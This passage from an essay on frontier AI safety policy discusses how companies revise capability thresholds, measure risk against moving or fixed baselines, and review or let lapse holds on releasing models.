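A company may change a threshold as its models approach it. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification, and outsiders could not easily tell whether a change was a sensible correction or a retreat. Karnofsky describes the first tripwires as educated guesses that companies would refine, and Anthropic's new definition of CB-2 may have been such a refinement. A company could remove much of the suspicion by applying a new threshold only to models it has not yet tested. It could also publish how its current model performs under both the old and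 new definitions.

The baseline can move as well. Stelling and colleagues report that several companies measure a model's risk relative to what competitors have already released. Suppose each company may add up to 10% to the risk from the most dangerous model available. If two companies took turns releasing models that each added the full 10%, both would stay within the limit, but after 20 releases the risk would be almost seven times (1.1²⁰) what it was at the start.

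A fixed baseline prevents this. In an early version of its policy, Anthropic compared the risk from its models with the risk at the time from sources such as search engines and textbooks. But a fixed baseline may also lead a company to withhold a model that adds nothing to what people can already get. The company could use the fixed baseline to decide when it needs stronger safeguards, and a current baseline only to judge how much a hold would achieve. It should also report the total increase in risk since the fixed date, so that regulators can see the companies' combined contribution.

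Finally, a hold may continue because nobody reviews it, which is easy to overlook once the company has moved on to its next model. The people who would have benefited from the old model are unlikely to know what they are missing, and the staff who could run the necessary tests have other work. The company may even prefer not to review the hold, since it could find that it had given up revenue for nothing.

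An expiry date forces someone to make a decision, but the company must also decide what happens if the evidence has not arrived by then. If the company began the hold with evidence for only part of the chain leading to harm, the hold should lapse. Otherwise, a company could withhold a model indefinitely by never running the experiments. If the harm was plausible but unquantifiable, and would be catastrophic and irreversible, the hold should continue, but only if the person responsible publishes the reason, explains what has delayed the evidence and sets a new expiry date.
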